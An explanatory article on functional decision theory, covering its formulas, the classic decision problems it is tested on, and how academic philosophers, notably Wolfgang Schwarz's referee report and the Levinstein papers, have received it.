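# How academic philosophers have received functional decision theory

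## What functional decision theory says

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of how an agent should choose when she is unsure how her options will turn out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed it with several collaborators at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. For about half a century, much of the argument among philosophers working on decision theory has been between two positions. According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that has the highest expected utility when the act itself is taken as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares offer FDT as a replacement for both. On their view, an agent should think of her decision as the output of a mathematical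 function and choose the output that would have the best results if the function produced it.

Most professional decision theorists who have written about FDT are unpersuaded. Some object that its central notion is undefined, others that its verdicts in certain cases are unacceptable, and others that its authors passed over older theories about rational dispositions. A few philosophers hold views close to it.

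MIRI came to decision theory through AI. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued that people who want to build a machine that decides well should first be able to state exactly what the best decision is, and that neither CDT nor EDT provides such a statement. The puzzles are much older than MIRI. The physicist William Newcomb devised the most important one, a problem about two boxes, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

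### Newcomb's problem

An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. A predictor who gets choices like this right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The contents of the boxes are now fixed. Should the agent take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing")?

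There are two natural ways to do the arithmetic, and they point in opposite directions. Treat dollars as a measure of utility, and look first at how people who make each choice fare on average. One-boxers find a full box 99% of the time:

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Two-boxers find a full box only 1% of the time, and otherwise leave with the contents of box A:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

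The agent's choice cannot change what is already in box B. If B is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking only B pays $1,000,000. If B is empty, taking both pays $1,000 and taking only B pays nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in either case. Followers of EDT decide by the averages and take one box, while followers of CDT reason from the fixed contents and take both.

### One formula for three theories

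CDT, EDT and FDT agree that an agent should maximise expected utility, and that expected utility is a weighted average: multiply how good each outcome is by how probable it is, then add up. They disagree about which probability to use. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, therefore write a single formula and vary one term in it. In slightly lighter notation than theirs:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P_a(o)\cdot U(o)$$

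Here *a* is an act open to the agent, *o* is a possible outcome, and *U(o)* is a number for how much she values that outcome. The sign Σ stands for a sum over all the outcomes. *P<sub>a</sub>(o)* is the probability of *o* on the supposition that she does *a*, and this is the term in dispute. With *x* for whatever the agent has observed so far, the rival readings are:

$$\text{EDT:}\quad P_a(o)=P(o \mid \text{Act}=a,\ \text{Obs}=x)$$

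$$\text{CDT:}\quad P_a(o)=P(o \mid do(\text{Act}=a),\ \text{Obs}=x)$$

$$\text{FDT:}\quad P_a(o)=P(o \mid do(\text{FDT}(P,G,x)=a))$$

In the line for EDT, the vertical bar means "given that". The agent treats her own act as evidence about the world and asks what she would expect if she learned of it. In Newcomb's problem, learning that she takes one box would make her 99% confident that the box is full, which gives the expected value of $990,000.

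The *do* in the line for CDT comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It requires a diagram, *G*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To work out *do(Act = a)*, the agent sets the variable Act to *a* by fiat, follows the arrows out of it, updates whatever they reach, and leaves everything else unchanged. No arrow leads from her act to the contents of box B, so the probability *p* that B is full is the same whichever act she imagines. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

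Yudkowsky and Soares use a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill to show why one might prefer this surgery to simple conditioning. If we learn that a sensible person took the $1, we can infer that she probably had a reason; perhaps a stranger nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, with the world otherwise as it is, she would just be poorer. Causal and functional decision theorists agree that the second kind of reasoning should guide choice.

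The formula for FDT keeps Pearl's operation but applies it to *FDT(P, G, x)* instead of Act. This variable stands for the output of the agent's decision function, the mathematical function from situations to choices that her deliberation computes. The function's inputs are her probabilities *P*, her diagram *G* and her observation *x*. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) summarize the change from CDT as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." The diagram needs arrows for logical as well as causal connections. Yudkowsky and Soares take these arrows as given, since nobody yet has a satisfactory account of what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output.

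### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares use a pair of pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe to explain why an arrow should lead from the agent's decision function to anything except her own behaviour. Someone types 6288 + 1048 into each. If one displays 7336, an onlooker can be confident that the other does too, though not certain, since a cosmic ray might have upset one of the circuits. This confidence does not rest on any signal between the machines, which may also differ in design. Even if humans had built one calculator and aliens the other, each having discovered arithmetic independently, the displays would still match because both machines compute the same sum.

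Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between two systems whose outputs match because they compute the same function. They contrast it with coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris one with a green one would leave the Tokyo one pink. Yudkowsky and Soares also count ordinary causation as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different.

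On this view, an accurate predictor is like the calculator in Tokyo. The predictor has a model of the agent, in her head, in notes or in a simulation, and bases her prediction on it. To the extent that the model is good, her prediction and the agent's choice are results of the same calculation, carried out twice.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent named Fiona who applies FDT to Newcomb's problem. Her model of the world includes a variable for the output of her own decision function, which lets her refer to that output before she has worked out its value. She first sets the variable to "one box". An arrow leads from it to her body, so in the scenario she is imagining she takes one box. Another arrow leads to the predictor's model of her, so with probability 99% the prediction is also "one box" and box B is full. Everything that does not depend on the function stays the same. This scenario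 has an expected value of $990,000. Fiona then returns to her original model, sets the variable to "two boxes", follows the same arrows, and gets an expected value of $11,000. She therefore takes one box.

A common worry is that Fiona, having reasoned this far, can be almost sure that box B is full, so she might as well take the other box too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she never compares her options by holding that belief fixed. When she asks what would happen if she took both boxes, she imagines a world in which her function outputs "two boxes", and in that world box B is probably empty. She does not believe that her choice sends a signal back in time to the predictor, but she thinks it is a mistake to imagine her choice changing while an accurate calculation of that choice stays the same.

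### The standard cases

FDT and EDT recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem and assign the same expected payoffs. They can differ when a correlation does not come from a shared calculation, and the usual example is the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. On standard EDT, she should refrain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. On CDT, she should smoke, because smoking does no harm. FDT gives the same answer as CDT. The lesion does not involve any calculation of what she will decide, so no arrow leads from her decision function to the cancer, and the chance of cancer is the same whether she imagines smoking or refraining.

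Another case is a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is the agent's psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and reason identically. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If they differ, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A follower of CDT defects, since her choice has no effect on her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. A follower of EDT cooperates because cooperating is evidence that her twin is cooperating too. A follower of FDT doesn't care about her twin's winnings, but she cooperates because the same reasoning determines both choices.

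EDT does worse in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival, and he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Being left behind is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she is safe in the city, paying brings her no benefit and no good news, so a follower of CDT or EDT would keep the money. She knows this about herself, so she cannot promise sincerely and stays in the desert. A follower of FDT would pay, so she can promise sincerely and gets the ride.

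The transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, has the same structure. Both boxes are made of glass, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she expected the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full. According to CDT and EDT, the agent should take both boxes, but according to FDT she should leave box A and its $1,000.

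| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take both boxes | take one box | take one box |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a twin | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | do not pay | do not pay | pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | take both boxes | take both boxes | take one box |

### Leaving money in plain sight

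The verdict in transparent Newcomb is the one most people find strange. In the ordinary version Fiona does not know what box B contains, but here she can see the million dollars, and she would get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

The theories differ in how they use an observation. CDT and EDT condition on the observation *x*. The agent discards every possibility in which she would have seen something else, then compares her acts within what remains. If she sees a full box, she therefore expects $1,001,000 from taking both boxes and $1,000,000 from taking one. FDT uses the observation only as an input to the decision function. When Fiona sees a full box, the variable she sets is the output of her function *on the input "full"*, but she does not rule out scenarios in which the box is empty.

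And the predictor's forecast depends on precisely that variable. Suppose its value is "one box". With probability 99% the predictor gets this right, fills the box, and Fiona collects $1,000,000. With probability 1% the predictor errs and leaves the box empty, in which case Fiona's function runs on the input "empty" instead. Write *q* for the probability that she would then take both boxes and so come away with $1,000. The total is

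$990,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000

Suppose instead that the value is "two boxes". Now the box is full only when the predictor errs:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + *q* × $990

An agent facing an empty box B has no reason to leave box A behind, so *q* should be 1. The comparison is then $990,010 against $11,000, though the value of *q* hardly affects it.

Fiona can reason this way without doubting her eyes. She reasons that she is now running the procedure she runs when she sees a full box, and that if this procedure led her to take two boxes, the box would most likely have been empty. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this conclusion sounds odd, but say that she should draw it about the box "even though she can clearly see that it is full".

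### Policies, and the theories behind FDT

One can reach the same verdict by a different route, which is how FDT's closest relative works. Let a policy be a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. In transparent Newcomb there are two possible observations and two acts, hence four policies. The prior expected utility of a policy is its expected utility computed with the probabilities the agent held before any observation in the problem. For a predictor with 99% accuracy, the four come out like this:

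| If B is full | If B is empty | Prior expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| take one box | take both | $990,010 |
| take one box | take one box | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take one box | $10,010 |

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, selects the policy with the highest prior expected utility. The agent then looks up what that policy assigns to her actual observation and does it. If *π* is a policy and *F* is the function by which the agent settles on one, a formula in the style of the others is

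$$EU(\pi)=\sum_{o} P(o \mid do(F=\pi))\cdot U(o)$$

where *P* contains no observations at all. The name "updateless" refers to this: the agent picks her policy before she updates on what she sees.

Soares and Fallenstein describe UDT as combining the choice of policies with the idea that the agent should imagine changes to the output of her algorithm, not just to her bodily movement. They credit that idea to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Yudkowsky's version was timeless decision theory (TDT). In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), he built it by adding uncertain computations to Pearl's causal diagrams and representing the decision itself as the output of such a computation. The wiki page *Timeless decision theory* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appeared, sums up TDT in a slogan that would fit FDT equally well: agents should decide as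 if determining the output of the abstract computation they implement.

Soares and Levinstein call FDT a generalisation of UDT and a successor to TDT. FDT is closer to UDT than its printed formula suggests. The formula compares acts, one observation at a time, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in footnotes that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy. They use the simpler version because it is easier to explain, and believe the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

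An agent who maximizes prior expected utility may have to accept a heavy loss in the situation she is actually in, as proponents of functional decision theory acknowledge. In one of their examples, a blackmailer has a computer program that will publish secrets, costing her and the victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim wires her $1,000. Because she fears ruining herself, she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of victims who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000, since the blackmail always comes, while a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, therefore refuses, even after she has received the blackmail letter and knows that this is one of the rare mistakes. If the error rate were above 0.1%, refusing would cost more on average than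 paying, and she would pay.

### The case its authors make

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the claim that agents who follow FDT end up with more utility as the basis for their other arguments. One of these concerns binding, which means committing one's later self to an act so that no further choice is made. A follower of CDT who knew that a transparent Newcomb problem was coming would bind herself to take one box, because doing so in advance *causes* the predictor to fill box B. A follower of EDT would also bind herself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. An agent who does so needs neither the resources nor the foresight that binding requires.

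Yudkowsky had already used binding in 2010 to make another point, that Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the smoking lesion. Many two-boxers defend their choice by analogy with such cases, which they think have the same structure because the agent's act is again evidence about something she cannot affect. But a follower of CDT who could bind herself beforehand would do so in Newcomb's problem and decline in the lesion case, where a commitment not to smoke would do nothing for her health. So the cases differ even by her own standards. Yudkowsky and Soares say they differ because a predictor models the agent and a lesion does not.

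A related argument is that a correct theory should endorse its own use. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that follows CDT and will shortly play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Before the copying, CDT favours rewriting the program so that it cooperates. After the copying, CDT favours leaving it alone, because the two programs are now causally separate. The rewrite CDT favours most thus protects the agent only against predictions not yet under way. If a blackmailer had copied the source code last week, CDT would give the program no reason to become one that refuses him, and the program might even pay to avoid the change. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some causal decision theorists accept that rationality can be inconsistent over time in this way, but Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve "rational" for procedures that do not recommend their own removal.

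Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to the value of information. A follower of EDT who expected to face the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because she does well only if she can't see the contents. Fiona, who follows FDT, wouldn't pay for one, because she does well either way.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the claim that two-boxing wins whatever the box contains assumes CDT. It compares the acts while holding the prediction fixed, which is CDT's way of imagining alternatives. They liken this to asking what would happen if a working calculator displayed 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remained 7336. If the match between choice and prediction is held fixed instead, two-boxing comes out worse.

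Soares and Levinstein try to avoid Newcomb's problem because intuitions about it are so divided. Their case against EDT involves a homeowner who has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She receives a letter from an honest and accurate predictor, saying that it sent the letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she will not pay. A follower of EDT pays, because paying would prove that the house has no termites. Followers of CDT and FDT do not pay, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

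They argue against CDT with a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting there. For $1 she can buy a truly random coin to choose the city for her, which gives her a 50% chance of survival. She values her life at $1,000. Under leading versions of CDT, she refuses the coin and dies. Those theories treat Death's location as fixed independently of her choice, so at least one city always seems to offer a 50% chance of survival or better, worth at least $500, while the coin is worth $499 after its price. Fiona buys the coin because, in the scenarios she considers, Death's prediction changes with her decision, and only the coin breaks that connection.

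Fiona may seem deluded, since she deliberates as though she could control an abstract function and, through it, past events. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a follower of CDT in a deterministic world is in no better position, because she weighs her options by imagining that she performs different acts when physics allows her only one. Fiona likewise imagines different outputs for a function that can have only one. They argue that Fiona can control the function in whatever sense the follower of CDT can control her act.

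## What was submitted, rejected and published

The people who developed FDT did most of their early writing outside philosophy journals. Wei Dai proposed UDT online in 2009, and Yudkowsky set out TDT in a report the following year. Researchers at MIRI later concluded that TDT was wrong to have the agent condition on what she observes. The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for money. On heads, he gives her a much larger sum, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. An agent who conditions on having seen tails gains nothing by paying, so a follower of TDT refuses. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion between people at MIRI and at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, failures like this are why UDT and FDT superseded TDT.

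The name "functional decision theory" dates from 2017. In March of that year, MIRI announced *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares had written with Ben Levinstein, a decision theorist at Rutgers University and the University of Illinois. In the announcement, a blog post titled *New paper*, MIRI presented FDT as an umbrella term that covers much of what the versions of UDT have in common, makes fewer philosophical commitments, and is easier to explain. Soares and Levinstein presented the paper that May in Seattle at the Formal Epistemology Workshop, a conference for philosophers and others who use formal methods to study knowledge and choice. The paper's example of a letter about termites came from a technical report that Soares and Fallenstein had written for MIRI in 2015.

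Yudkowsky and Soares put *Functional Decision Theory* online in the same year. They also submitted it to a philosophy journal, and by the end of 2018 the editors had rejected it. In November 2019 MIRI reported that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a revised version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in which Soares and Levinstein defend the same theory. It appeared in the May 2020 issue, with Levinstein's name first.

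### The referee's report

We know about the rejection from *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), an edited version of the referee report by Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory. Schwarz does not normally publish his reports, but he made an exception because the authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory struggles within it. He had advised the journal to allow a resubmission with major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision, a decision he calls understandable.

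Schwarz says a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought that Yudkowsky and Soares met only the first of these standards. He also thinks their theory is wrong, but he did not count that against publication, since he is rarely convinced by the papers journals publish.

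Schwarz finds the paper unclear because it seems to contain two different theories. Suppose the boxes are transparent and box B is empty. Schwarz says that, in ordinary English, if you took only box B, you would get an empty box. For much of the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to say that you would get a million dollars. If they mean this, FDT is a version of CDT and not a rival to it, because several leading causal decision theorists already define the value of an act by what would happen if the agent did it. The only dispute would be about what *would* happen, and Yudkowsky and Soares would need to argue for their surprising answer. Schwarz thinks they can't do so by pointing out that one-boxers get rich in the long run, because that has no bearing on what an English conditional means. He does allow that when a predictor is very reliable, the conditional can be read in a way that makes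 their answer true.

Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares ask what would happen if *FDT recommended* taking only box B. Cases of blackmail show that this differs from asking what would happen if the agent took only box B. FDT favours refusing to pay because blackmailers tend to leave refusers alone. The scenarios that count in favour of refusing are therefore mostly ones in which the agent is never blackmailed. She doesn't refuse in these scenarios, so they can't be what would happen if she refused. Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to stop discussing what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way, and to discuss only what would happen if FDT gave a certain output in a certain problem. The formula in the version they posted online already has this form, so the trouble is mainly in the surrounding prose.

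The confusion also affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a representation theorem that the philosopher James Joyce proved for CDT carries over to FDT. Representation theorems derive the rule of maximizing expected utility from simpler constraints on an agent's preferences, and they are among the main general arguments for standard decision theories. Joyce's theorem requires that an agent who supposes she does something be certain, within that supposition, that she does it. FDT violates this requirement in the blackmail case, because on the supposition that FDT recommends refusing, there is probably no blackmail to refuse. Schwarz objected to the claim that a representation theorem was readily available, though he did not think a paper on FDT needed one.

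He also complained that the paper did not explain how to suppose that a mathematical function has a different output, and that it did not mention earlier theories that FDT closely resembles.

### What the referee said about CDT and EDT

Yudkowsky and Soares spend a good deal of their paper criticizing CDT and EDT. Schwarz found these criticisms "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". The paper's objection to EDT is its verdict in medical cases like the smoking lesion, although defenders of EDT such as Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have argued that a case would have to be highly unusual to have the required structure. The paper's objection to CDT is its verdict in Ahmed's case of the random coin, but according to Schwarz most causal decision theorists do not think CDT gets this case wrong. He also denies that philosophers generally agree that both theories are faulty, and says that showing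 they are faulty takes more than going over famous examples again.

One of the outright mistakes he identifies concerns acts that an agent is certain she will not perform. On EDT, the value of an act *B* depends on the probability of each outcome *o* given *B*. The textbook definition is

$$P(o \mid B)=\frac{P(o \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

If the agent is certain that she will do *A* instead, then *P(B)* is zero, and the formula requires dividing zero by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares repeatedly claim that EDT then requires her to do *A*. Schwarz had to guess at their reasoning, and suggested that they may think the value of *B* is undefined and that any number is greater than an undefined one. Many theorists reject the first step, because there are ways to make sense of probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero. Schwarz did not see why anyone would find the second step plausible.

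He seems to be right. If *B* has no value, then *A* is neither better nor worse than *B*, and EDT does not rank them. This would be a problem for EDT, since a theory of choice should be able to give some assessment of an option that the agent has ruled out. But it is a different problem from the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which EDT requires the agent to do whatever she already expects to do.

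Schwarz also argues that Yudkowsky and Soares misdescribe CDT. They say that causal decision theorists ask us to imagine the agent's bodily movement changing while her decision function stays the same, which they consider impossible. Schwarz replies that when a causal decision theorist considers what would happen if you took one box, she can imagine that your decision function outputs "one box" and that your hand follows. She only insists that the contents of the boxes stay as they are. Schwarz adds that philosophers have worked out many detailed versions of CDT, and that Yudkowsky and Soares ignore almost all of them in favour of Pearl's, which he considers sketchy by comparison.

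Schwarz is partial to CDT. He says he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a verdict he would call problematic, so a list of counterexamples will not impress him. His complaints about misdescription are harder to attribute to partisanship, since a follower of EDT could make the same point about acts of probability zero. He thinks the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revision. Highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and he says the editors rejected this one mainly because it was not as clear and accurate as it could have been. He denies that they rejected it because its authors were outsiders.

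### The argument of the published article

*Cheating Death in Damascus* has a simpler plan. Soares and Levinstein look for cases in which almost anyone would say that CDT or EDT goes wrong, diagnose each theory's error, and offer FDT as the theory that avoids both. They argue that EDT treats some irrelevant correlations as relevant to choice, while CDT treats some relevant ones as irrelevant. They use the termite letter against EDT and, against CDT, a family of cases in which Death predicts where the agent will be.

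The simplest of these, based on a case by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, is Ahmed's problem without the coin, and with a charge of $1 for fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo. Death's prediction is never wrong, and the agent again values her life at $1,000. Let *p* be her confidence that she will stay, which is also her confidence that Death will be in Damascus. Since CDT treats his location as independent of her choice, it gives these values:

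Stay: $1,000 × (1 − *p*)

Flee: $1,000 × *p* − $1

If she is 90% confident that she will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899, so she has a reason to flee. But as she becomes more inclined to flee, she also becomes more confident that Death is in Aleppo, which lowers the value of fleeing. Joyce's version of CDT tells her to keep revising her confidence until the two values are equal, which happens when she is 50.05% confident that she will stay. At that point she may do either. So a follower of CDT will sometimes pay a dollar to travel to Aleppo, knowing that she will die when she gets there. A follower of FDT stays at home, because she expects to die in either city and staying saves her the dollar.

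This case does not refute every version of CDT, because causal decision theorists disagree about what to do when deliberation is unstable in this way. The random coin has the same limitation. Soares and Levinstein say in a note that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it. So they constructed a new case, Death on Olympus, to cover every standard version.

The agent can now stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she avoids Death, she lives forever, which she values at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she talks to the gods afterwards, which she values at $1,501. Surviving on Olympus is therefore worth $1,000 − $1,001 = −$1, and dying there is worth $1,501 − $1,001 = $500. Dying in either city is worth nothing.

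| Agent's choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Each column is a place where Death might already be waiting. In every column, Olympus pays less than either city. A causal decision theorist can't change which column she is in, so she won't climb. She goes to one of the cities, Death meets her there, and she gets nothing. A follower of FDT thinks that Death's location depends on the output of her decision function. She therefore compares only the three cells in which Death has predicted correctly, which are worth $0, $0 and $500, and climbs Olympus. A follower of EDT also climbs, but Soares and Levinstein think she does so for the wrong reason, because she would treat any other correlation the same way.

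Soares and Levinstein conclude that CDT's view of what depends on an agent's choice is "hopelessly impoverished". A committed two-boxer can reply that she already accepts that agents who take the option that is better in every state can end up poorer when a predictor is involved, and that she does not think this makes them irrational. Suppose she is in Damascus and sure that Death is there too. She will wish she were in Aleppo, not on Olympus, where she would survive at a net loss of a dollar, which she considers slightly worse than dying in Damascus. The climb never looks like a good idea to her as she deliberates. Death on Olympus does rule out the replies available in the simpler cases, but it does so by reproducing the structure of Newcomb's problem, which they had hoped not to rely on.

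### An objection they take up

Soares and Levinstein also discuss cases that might count against FDT. In one, Andy Egan's psychopath button, pressing the button kills all psychopaths. The agent would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and she does not want to die. On the reading Soares and Levinstein prefer, being a psychopath means being disposed to act in certain ways. Whether she is a psychopath then depends on her decision function, so under FDT she does not press the button.

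Joyce's murder lesion case is harder. The agent is aiming a gun at a despot and cares only about how her country will fare. She values killing him at 10, shooting and missing at −30, and not shooting at 0. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake, so they always miss. People without the lesion always hit. The agent doesn't know whether she has it.

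A follower of CDT again deliberates until her options are equally good, which happens when her confidence that she has the lesion reaches 25%:

0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0

Soares and Levinstein calculate that if the correlation is nearly perfect, so that almost everyone who shoots has the lesion, followers of CDT will still shoot a quarter of the time and average about −7.5, whereas people who never shoot get 0.

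It would be awkward if FDT gave the same advice as CDT, and at first sight it does. Soares and Levinstein reply that the case is underdescribed. FDT, as they define it, is a mathematical function, and a lesion can't change what a mathematical function outputs for given inputs. If the lesion affects whether people shoot, it must do so by bypassing FDT. They suggest one way to fill in the story. With probability *y*, an agent's wiring makes her shoot or abstain whatever FDT recommends, and the lesion affects which of these it does. The rest of the time she does as FDT says, and then her chance of having the lesion is just the 20% found in the population. Shooting adds

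(1 − *y*) × [0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10] = 2 − 2*y*

This is positive as long as FDT has any influence at all, so FDT tells her to shoot.

They concede that people who shoot may still do worse on average than people who don't, but they attribute this to factors outside FDT's control, which they argue a decision theory should not take into account. This may be right, but it is very close to what two-boxers say when asked why one-boxers are richer. The two sides disagree about what an agent controls, and comparing payoffs doesn't resolve that disagreement.

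### How the two papers differ

In the manuscript, Soares and Levinstein describe EDT as fatally flawed, and they say in the abstract that both leading theories face "fatal counterexamples". The abstract they published in the journal omits the word "fatal", but the published article isn't noticeably milder about rival theories.

The larger difference is in how much the authors claim for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say that in every fair problem, roughly meaning one where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, "FDT performs at least as well as CDT and EDT (and often better)". Soares and Levinstein say they are sketching a theory to be developed over a series of papers. They count Newcomb's problem as evidence for neither side, and they say FDT will remain underspecified in important respects until somebody works out how to reason about logical impossibilities. MIRI's announcement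 of the 2017 version was bolder than the paper. The institute wrote that FDT handles "the full gamut of known decision problems", although it added in a note that no particular model of decision theory was yet entirely satisfactory.

Several of Schwarz's complaints also have less force against the published article. Soares and Levinstein define expected utility by what would happen if the agent's algorithm had a certain output, and they say that this is where they depart from CDT. They too use Pearl's formalism for CDT, but they also engage with two recent versions of the theory, by Joyce and Frank Arntzenius. They make no claim about representation theorems. They name Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier as philosophers with related ideas, but don't compare FDT with those philosophers' proposals. They also explain why they use the termite letter against EDT instead of the much better-known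 smoking lesion. Defenders of EDT have a standard reply to the lesion, the "tickle defence", according to which an agent who notices her own craving to smoke already has whatever evidence smoking would give her, but this reply does not work for the termite letter.

Other complaints apply to both papers. Soares and Levinstein rely on the random coin, and find it hard to believe that even staunch defenders of CDT would refuse to buy it. Schwarz says that most of them see nothing wrong with CDT's verdict. Soares and Levinstein also give no account of what would follow if a function had a different output. They say so in the manuscript, but the published abstract omits its final sentence, which warned readers that a full theory would need such an account. *The Journal of Philosophy* therefore published a defence of FDT with its main gap still open. This supports Schwarz's view that the other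 paper was rejected mainly because of how it presented the theory, though two decisions by different editors are weak evidence.

The article had changed since the workshop. In 2017 Soares and Levinstein linked Death to the agent by having him run a copy, or near copy, of her decision procedure. In the later manuscript he may instead own an appointment book that lists where she will be. Soares and Levinstein now accept any reliable method, as long as the prediction depends on what her procedure outputs.

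### Levinstein's own position

Levinstein is the only author of these papers who has made his career in academic philosophy, so people who want to know whether any academic decision theorist accepts FDT have looked to him. An undated University of Illinois profile describes him as a proponent of FDT "(on some days)". The same sentence calls him a proponent of "accuracy first", an approach to the theory of knowledge, without that qualification.

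His later writing is more detached. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) discuss David Lewis's charge that EDT tells people to manage the news, like an ostrich with its head in the sand. They think Lewis was right about EDT but chose the wrong example, and they use FDT to show why. EDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem because it would be good news. FDT also recommends one-boxing, but it uses the same equation for expected utility as CDT and differs from CDT only in what it counts as under the agent's influence, so one-boxing is not ostrich-like in itself. They make this point "whatever the merits or demerits" of FDT. They mention but do not answer the objections they expect from causal decision theorists, which are that FDT gives wrong verdicts, uses the wrong counterfactuals, and perhaps relies on bad metaphysics. Throughout, they describe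 the beliefs of functional decision theorists as other people's beliefs.

They replace Newcomb's problem with the example of a prisoner called John, whose captors have tossed a fair coin. The captors will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light that is either red or green. The chance of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that it is also red in any later round. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is sure that he will make the same choice whenever he sees red.

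John now sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he is someone who pays, either both lights are red, so the second adds no information and the chance of torture is 90%, or the first was green and the second is red, so they cancel out and the chance is 50%. His confidence should then be between 50% and 90%. Paying is therefore good news, and a follower of EDT would pay. Followers of CDT and FDT keep the dollar, since nothing John does affects the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the calculation depends on a disputed view about how to reason when one has lost track of the time.

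Isaacs and Levinstein explain FDT, use it as a step in an argument, and work out what it recommends in a new case. But because Levinstein is a co-author, their paper is weak evidence that anyone else in the profession has taken up the theory.

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, a critic of FDT, first wrote that Levinstein was the only academic decision theorist who accepted it. He then added a correction saying that Levinstein does not accept FDT either, "So I think the number is literally zero!" The correction fits the tone of Levinstein's paper with Isaacs, and is compatible with his having once co-written a defence of the theory. The count is Bentham's Bulldog's impression, not the result of a survey. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that many accomplished philosophers now work partly in industry and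 that a good number of them accept some form of FDT, but did not name any.

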